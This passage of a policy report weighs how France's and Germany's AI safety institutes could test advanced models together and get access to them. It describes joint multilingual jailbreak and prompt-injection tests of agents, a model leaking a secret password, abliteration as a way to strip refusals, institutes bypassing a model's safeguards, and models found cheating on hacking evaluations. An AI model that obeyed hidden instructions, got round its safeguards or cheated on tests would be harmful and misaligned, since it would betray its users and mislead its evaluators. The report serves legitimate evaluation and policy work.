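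The concern is serious for unreleased models, because that is where the Commission's powers are least certain and national institutes depend most on goodwill. The solution that would suit DE-AISI's dealings with the German regulators would also work with the AI Office. The two institutes could freely share test methods and all results on released models, but pass on confidential findings about unreleased models only with the developer's consent or in an emergency. They could agree on this with the AI Office without changing the AI Act.

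## What joint tests by several countries' institutes have found

Shared results are useful only if the institute receiving them knows how the other produced them. If INESIA reported that a model had solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks and DE-AISI measured 45%, one of them might have made a mistake, or they might have run slightly different tests without noticing. Other institutes have had this problem repeatedly since they began testing models together in 2024.

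### A network that includes France but not Germany

Most of the joint tests came from the international network that governments had called for in Seoul. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change also removed the word "safety" from the name, as the American institute had done when it was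 renamed.

France belongs to the network in its own right. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after the network met in Seoul that July, still did not list Germany as a member. At that point Germany took part only through the EU, which the AI Office represents. This made sense while Germany had no institute to send, but it now has DE-AISI.

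Until Germany joins, INESIA can tell its German partner what the members discuss, which may be one of its more useful roles under the July agreement. Germany also has a route through Britain. The two countries' joint statement covers testing and international standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*, and both governments want their work to feed into the wider community of public institutes.

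The members have published three joint exercises, the last of them in two parts.

| Published | Who ran the tests | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| June 2025 | Mainly Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Mainly Singapore | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks for AI agents in each of nine languages |
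| July 2025, hacking | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 exercises for AI agents |

In all three, the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together, and they treated the scores as secondary.

### How one model got two scores

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the 2024 pilot exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nearly all of which leading models could already solve. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. Even so, their results differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore at first measured 89.9% correct answers, while the final American figure was 96.4% and the British one 94.8%.

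The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of an answer, and their programs extracted the final number from the text in different ways. If the limit cuts the model off before it gives the final number, the program counts a failure. A program that accepts only a bare number also counts a failure when the right answer is 42 and the model writes "42 euros". After the teams fixed such problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

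GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so Singapore's two scores correspond to about

0.899 × 1,319 ≈ 1,186 and 0.962 × 1,319 ≈ 1,269 correct answers.

The model gained 83 correct answers without becoming any better at mathematics. The usual margin of error, even correctly calculated, would not have revealed the problem. The standard error, which estimates how much a score could vary by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a score *p* on *n* questions. For Singapore's first score of 89.9%, this is about 0.8 percentage points, but the score was more than six points too low.

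Scores can differ because institutes prompt a model differently, even when none of them has made a mistake. The same institutes also used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some questions the text does not answer. Its F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and measured 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason first, spent extra time improving detailed instructions, and got 82.7.

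The American score is the best guide to what the model can do with expert help, and the British one is closer to what someone typing a simple question would get, so none of these scores is the single true one. If INESIA tested one model the American way and DE-AISI tested another the British way, their governments could easily mistake a difference in prompts for a difference between the models.

### Safeguards in ten languages

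A single institute can hardly employ native speakers of ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network's members pooled theirs to test the safeguards of two open models. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests, and each institute then judged the answers in the languages its staff knew.

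On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The testers did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though the gap was within about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. But English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model's rate of acceptable answers was about 14% lower in English than in its best other language.

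In the French team's tests, both models gave acceptable answers to more than 90% of the French prompts in the two sets that did not focus on jailbreaks. Against jailbreaks, they did equally well when an attacker disguised forbidden words, but their rate of acceptable answers fell to 20% when the attacker manipulated the format of the answer. An average can hide such a low rate, even though a real attacker would use the method that works.

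Translation also caused problems. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese annotator worked, so fulfilling the request would no longer break the law there. France and Germany generally protect works for 70 years after the author's death, and Eliot died in 1965. The two institutes would therefore have to check even the answer key for differences in national law.

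Neither this exercise nor the later one on agents included German, probably because no German institute was there to translate the prompts and judge the answers. The network's exercises therefore provide no evidence of how well safeguards hold up in German, though they may well hold up about as well as in French. DE-AISI could test this with fairly little work by translating the existing prompts, which are public, and asking INESIA how it handled the doubtful cases.

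### AI agents and misleading pass rates

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested two agents with simulated tools, so that a failure could not harm anyone. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal the user's data or money. In a third group, the user asked for something ordinary but risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

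To pass, an agent had to refuse a criminal task, finish a harmless one without obeying the hidden instructions, and leave out the password or ask the user what to do. The larger, closed model passed an average of 46% of the tasks across the languages, and the smaller, open one passed 23%. These rates are far below those for conversation in the earlier exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that safeguards that work in a chat are less effective once a model can act.

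An agent could fail a task by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to operate the tools, so a low pass rate does not mean that it did harm in every failed case. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The French contributors concluded that testers should report each type of task separately. They are right, because an agent that refuses everything and one that obeys every harmful request could end up with similar overall scores.

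The Canadian team found that when agents started on a harmful task, they often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi. The agents had trouble with the Farsi tools and were no more cautious than in English. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Any institute could mistake this kind of incompetence for safety and then find the next version of the model more dangerous than it expected.

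### Human and automated graders

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so testers often have another language model grade them. In the language exercise, this automated grader disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 8.3% of the French ones. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%. Agents were harder to grade, with one automated grader disagreeing with the humans on 15 to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23 to 41%, depending on the language.

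The graders tended to be too lenient. They typically erred by accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In a French test described by Vij and colleagues, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The automated grader marked the secret as kept. But in Mandarin, both graders of the agent tasks were stricter than the humans, so an institute cannot correct for the bias by deducting a fixed amount.

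Human judgement isn't perfectly reliable either. The annotators disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Sometimes an annotator judged the same answer differently the second time. Still, in more than 80% of the cases where a model got different marks in English and another language, the cause was a real difference between its answers.

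France tried to improve the automated grader used in the agent exercise, which had to decide whether a task was malicious before judging what the agent had done. Because the testers already knew which tasks were malicious, the French team removed that step and added a question about whether the tools had failed. It tried the new instructions on only one other model, as a proof of concept, and Seah and colleagues do not report how much they helped. But INESIA could share tested instructions of this kind with DE-AISI under the promise to share best practices.

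### Settings that matter, and some that did not

Three bodies, including the EU's AI Office, ran the hacking part of the exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open models 40 hard tasks from a collection called Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. Each model had ten attempts per task and could read and write up to 2.5 million tokens. The testers then usually changed one setting at a time to measure its effect.

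The choice of exercises affected the results most. In one comparison, the models solved about 57% and 68% of the InterCode exercises but about 8% and 11% of the Cybench exercises. Removing one of the agents' programming tools made less difference than expected because the agents found workarounds.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, that model tried many more approaches to the InterCode exercises, but its average score fell by about 39%. The detailed results and the concluding section name different models as the one affected, presumably because of a mistake in the conclusions.

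Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. That finding was sound but did not last, because newer models can make use of the extra computation. In July 2026 the British and American institutes set a limit of 100 million tokens, forty times the original, for an attack on a simulated company network. If INESIA and DE-AISI had copied the 2025 limit into a permanent agreement, they would now be underestimating the models they test.

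The records of the attempts also revealed faults in the tests. The instructions for one exercise named a file "encrypt.txt" that was called "encrypt.py", and this alone made four of ten attempts fail. Signs of a problem with the test environment, such as a missing file or a broken connection, appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A stronger model might have found a way around many of these problems, so not all of the failures were the testers' fault, but the tests probably understated what the models could do.

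### The British-American tests

Britain and the United States went further than the rest of the network by testing models together before their release. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to run joint tests, share access to models and exchange staff. That autumn they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, but the way the institutes divided the work is still instructive.

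According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the two institutes ran separate, complementary tests for their joint evaluation. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Both institutes compared Claude with the same three older models, and they gave Anthropic their findings before the release. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered the first three subjects but not safeguards.

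The American institute tested hacking with 40 public challenges. Claude solved 32.5% of them and the best of the older models solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately. Claude solved 36% of those at apprentice level, compared with 29% for the best older model. Because the two institutes used different challenges, their results neither contradict nor confirm each other.

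Using different methods was an advantage in testing safeguards. Both institutes got around Claude's protections. The American institute used publicly available jailbreaks, and the British institute also used some of its own. When two teams succeed with different methods, that is better evidence of a general weakness than when the second team repeats the first one's attack.

The British withheld their biology findings, so only the American ones were published. A joint test therefore does not oblige a state to publish everything, which should reassure French and German security officials. The institutes could agree beforehand which findings each may withhold from the public and which they must still share with each other.

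By 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), were publishing their results as a single assessment. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make the trained parameters available by 27 July. On 23 July the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

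Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model in this field. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models did so in about half of the 41 tasks. In the attack on the simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

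Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. An institute that reports the average success rate would report 10%, while one that reports whether a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts would report a success. Both measures are reasonable, but a minister who saw only one result could get a very different impression depending on which it was.

The assessment bases its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on a single set of tasks, and nobody was defending the simulated network. But it appeared within a week of the model's release, early enough to prepare for the open version. It is a good example of what France and Germany could do together. Two institutes can do this without a large network of partners, as Singapore and South Korea also showed. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes their joint test of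 whether agents leak data in customer service and office work.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network listed eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, and choose settings that fit its purpose. They should check the quality of results even when money is short, report each evaluation separately, and state the uncertainty. They should also make their main findings understandable to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures.

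Few evaluators would disagree with any of this, but the American institute was cautious. It called the result a "preliminary consensus" and said it would continue to advocate for American interests in the network (CAISI, 2026).

The open questions are more relevant to a small institute. The members had not settled what evaluators with limited resources should do first or how much they should reveal about dangerous capabilities. They differed on how flexible report templates should be and whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. They also did not know how best to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them.

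Three members addressed some of these questions in July. INESIA advised evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with a light test and go deeper if it finds something. This is sensible advice on priorities, but a light test that finds nothing should not be taken as proof that a model is safe, especially for hacking skills. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous test material. Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems.

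The network, abbreviated NAAIMES, also published its first detailed guidance in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers existing tests that a program or another model can grade. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps a person to do harm. It also leaves most questions about agents to other publications, although the network intends to work on agents next. The omitted tests matter most to a safety institute, so INESIA and DE-AISI cannot rely on this guidance alone.

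### What two institutes have to settle first

The most useful idea in the guidance is to separate how a model produces its answers from how testers score them. The institutes should always use the same scoring criteria and the same grader, because otherwise differences in scores could come from the graders rather than the model. Whether they should also use identical prompts and settings depends on what they want to know. If they are testing whether safeguards are weaker in German than in French, they should change only the language. To find out how dangerous a model could be when used by experts, each institute should look for the prompts and tools that bring out its strongest performance, and report how much effort that took.

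This search for the best performance can inflate a score if testers improve their prompts on the same tasks they later report, much as practising with the actual exam inflates a student's grade. NAAIMES therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80% of the tasks to improve the prompts and keeping 20 to 30% for the final measurement. With a set of 40 tasks, that leaves only 8 to 12 for the final score, so a single task changes the result by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points. This gives small institutes a good reason to build larger sets of tasks together.

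They would also have to record the exact version of the model and the company that hosts it, since some hosts run a compressed version that performs worse. They would have to record whether the safeguards were on, which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, and how the testers counted attempts in which the test environment broke down. Summary scores are not enough to check any of this. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking skills, and to find cheating, testers have to look at what the model did.

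Full records are easy to exchange for public tasks but not for secret ones, because the records would reveal the test. INESIA and DE-AISI could partly get around this by first running the same public tasks on the same model, each with its own equipment. If their scores differed, they could compare records to find the cause, as the three institutes did in 2024. If the scores matched, each would have more reason to trust the other's results on tasks it is not allowed to see.

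## How European evaluators get access to advanced models

INESIA and DE-AISI both need access to a model before they can run the same tasks on it. They can download an open model such as Kimi K3. With a closed model, the developer decides how much access outsiders get, and in 2026 the US government started to decide as well.

### What each kind of access reveals

An institute can buy an account like any other customer and send the model prompts through the public interface. This requires no special agreement and shows what an ordinary user or a criminal can get out of the product. But the company can read the prompts and may suspend the account if the institute keeps asking for attack code. It can also change the model or its filters between tests without telling anyone.

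Refusals are a bigger problem because they can hide what a model is able to do. Suppose an institute gives a model 100 hacking tasks through the public interface, and the model solves 12, fails 18 and refuses 70. The testers learn that the safeguards stop most requests, but not what an attacker could do after getting around them. If the company also gives the testers access to a version with fewer safeguards, and that version solves 60 of the same tasks, the public test missed 48 tasks the model can do.

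Some companies already offer such versions to selected customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Testers can remove the safeguards from an open model themselves, as can attackers. In a technique called abliteration, they find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the model's parameters to suppress it.

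Access before release mainly gives the company time to repair faults before anyone exploits them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, even if the testers see no more of the model than customers will later. But the testers may have only a week or two, and if the company is still changing the model, the version they test may differ slightly from the one it releases.

Evaluators can learn things from internal documents that they can't learn by prompting a model, such as whether the company knew about a weakness or how often its filters fail in real use. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that regulators should also see the decisions behind a safety claim, including what the company counts as a conclusive evaluation and when it stops testing. This matters because a company that stops at the first reassuring result could publish much the same safety report as one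 that keeps attacking its model for a month.

### Évian: who may use the models at all

In June 2026 European evaluators risked losing even the access that ordinary customers have. The US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Newswav's *Minister* reports that Anthropic blocked access the day after it announced the order. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, warned that without a more serious approach to AI "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims".

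The leaders of the G7, seven large industrialised democracies, met at Évian in France the following week. Macron called for stronger international regulation and closer cooperation among democracies, partly to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. Merz wanted Europe to engage with Washington so that every country could still benefit from the technology. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also sought closer cooperation with the United States. She wanted both sides to deploy advanced AI faster in areas such as industry and health care, and to keep the most powerful models trustworthy and safe.

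dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) does not report any of the three asking specifically for state evaluators to see the models. Merz came closest, but he was talking about access for users, and a bank that is allowed to use Mythos does not also get the developer's internal test records. Macron's concern about authoritarian regimes could even be used to argue for export restrictions, since the simplest way to keep a model from the wrong people is to limit who gets it.

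The leaders did not agree on a joint declaration, but Macron said several democratic powers would start building a cooperation platform in the coming months to set common AI standards, including for cybersecurity. Such standards could make access easier to negotiate, because a developer might have to open its model only once for a test that several countries accept. SecurityWeek reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also asked at the summit for an "international forum" where countries could draw up rules for AI.

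On 26 June the US government relaxed its order, but only for selected American organisations. More than 100 companies and institutions were to get Mythos 5, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The Franco-German Council met in Brühl three weeks later. Surprisingly, given the events of the previous month, the ministers left access to models out of their paragraph on AI safety.

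### The Paris Call of 9 November

Macron included the companies in his next attempt. On 9 November he brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, including Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but the United States did not sign.

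The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom the next day. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), also from 10 November, counts twelve states on the French presidency's list, including Kenya, but describes the United Kingdom and Japan as absent. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which explains why the lists grew but not why they conflict over these two countries.

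Germany is on neither the Canadian nor the Dutch list. Technomedia does not name all twelve states, so Germany may have joined by then, but it does not seem to have been among the first. That is odd, because Germany had agreed in July to deepen its work with France on this subject. The signatories also don't match the group of democracies that Macron had described at Évian, since they include Bahrain, a monarchy in which the king holds most of the power.

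Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, although all three made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. A European institute could therefore remind OpenAI of what it signed in Paris but could not do the same with Google.

The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support tests by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. That leaves each developer to judge what is appropriate. A developer that has never shown a European institute an unreleased model could argue that its existing practice is to show none. The developers do not promise evaluators pre-release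 access, a version with fewer safeguards or internal documents, and they do not say that state institutes count as qualified.

A more demanding passage commits all the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by the competent national authorities, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. The AI Act already gives this commitment some practical meaning in the EU, but companies in countries without such standards have nothing to comply with.

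No one can enforce any of this through the Paris Call itself. Technomedia notes that the signatories set no timetable or penalties and left the terms of access open. They also did not agree on shared risk limits, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as lacking any means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc. The companies had gone further in one respect in Seoul, where they promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below a threshold that each company set for itself.

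The signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection, which could include test tools and instructions for attacking safeguards. Small institutes may benefit most from this less prominent promise. DE-AISI could use such material straight away, without negotiating with anyone. In the versions that the Élysée and the Dutch government published, the signatories also list verification among the areas where they urgently need results. The Canadian version lacks the word, perhaps because it reproduces an earlier draft.

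### What European bodies have obtained

The BSI was the first German authority known to have approached Anthropic about Mythos. In April 2026 its president, Claudia Plattner, said that the agency had learned how the model works from conversations with its developers but had not yet been able to test it (*Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026)). Of the eight European cybersecurity authorities Politico asked, only the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. In the United States, twelve technology companies and about 40 other organisations were already using Mythos to check software. Conversations can help an agency prepare for new attacks, but without testing Mythos, the BSI had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the model could do.

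OpenAI was more forthcoming, and in May it offered the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber (Newman and Figueiredo, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, 2026). The cyber model was available only as a limited preview for vetted security teams, but European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities were also due to get it (Quartz, 2026). It was still uncertain which EU body would receive access. A Commission spokesman said on 11 May that it could be the AI Office, the Commission's digital department or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Agence Europe, *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5*, 2026).

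The offer was mainly about defence. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes OpenAI's George Osborne, a former British finance minister, as saying the aim was to ensure that European institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were "properly defended". A security team that uses a model to find security flaws in a power company's software learns something about the model's abilities. But an evaluator would also want to attack the safeguards, compare different versions and publish the failures, and OpenAI may not have meant to allow that.

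Anthropic took longer to grant access. It declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice. Commission officials then planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The following week, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that ENISA would get access to the model. The American order on foreign nationals came soon afterwards. In September, Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) that the EU had access.

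| European body | Company and model | Known result | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | Anthropic, Mythos | Talks but no test as of April 2026 | None |
| AI Office | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Offer in May 2026 | For the cyber model, a limited preview for vetted teams |
| ENISA | Anthropic, Mythos | Access planned in early June 2026; EU access reported in September | Unclear |

Neither INESIA nor DE-AISI appears in these accounts, and it is unclear whether either has an access agreement with a developer. Germany had not yet decided to create DE-AISI when most of the talks took place, and developers and institutes often keep such agreements confidential. The AI Office and ENISA were offered valuable access to restricted models, but not a standing right to test new models before release. The British institute is the only one in Europe known to have had regular access before release.

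### Whether France and Germany gain by asking together

Even the British institute's access was fragile. In September 2026, reports said that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let it test their new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time within a month. On 12 October, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced that the institute would keep its early access after a hold by the White House. If the White House can interrupt such an experienced institute's work, a joint letter from Paris and Berlin would hardly have protected INESIA and DE-AISI.

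For models from American companies, then, the US government probably matters most, followed by the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, behaved differently in May. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* described the EU that spring as dependent on companies volunteering access. This partly changed on 2 August, when the Commission gained the legal power to demand access. A Commission spokesman had said in May that the EU would use the new powers to get access to Mythos if necessary.

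The EU's access to Anthropic's model became public about five weeks after those powers took effect, but the AI Act may not have been the cause. Anthropic had been preparing to admit ENISA before the American order, so the EU may have received late what it would have received anyway. The Commission's power is also weakest when Europe most needs it, which is when the US government keeps a model off the European market altogether. The Commission then has little to threaten the developer with, because it cannot withdraw a product that is not on sale in Europe.

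France and Germany have no such power over models, alone or together, but they can make a request easier to accept. A developer dealing with one Franco-German team needs one confidentiality agreement, one secure connection and perhaps one week of its engineers' time, half of what two separate requests would take. The two institutes could also offer something in return, such as tests in French and German or ANSSI's and the BSI's knowledge of real attacks. The BSI had contact with Anthropic in April, when seven other authorities had none. This suggests that technical reputation helps, though the size of the German market may have helped too.

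Asking for access together also has a drawback, because a confidential result is more likely to leak when more governments see it. A company might therefore prefer to deal with a single institute it trusts. Until France and Germany agree on rules for sharing findings, the partnership could even make access harder to get.

France and Germany may have more influence in Brussels than with AI companies in San Francisco. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. If the Commission took up the idea, it would need people with the right skills and security clearances, and France and Germany could offer to lend them. The two governments could also raise access with Washington as part of the wider talks that Merz called for at Évian. Trade and defence give them more to bargain with than two small institutes have.

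In the meantime, the two institutes could start with Mistral, a Paris-based company that signed the Paris Call. They could ask for an unreleased model, a version with fewer safeguards and the company's own test records. Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones, and both governments want the company to succeed, so a favourable result would convince few people. But INESIA and DE-AISI would learn how to run a confidential test together, and if Mistral refused, they could not attribute the refusal to the US government.
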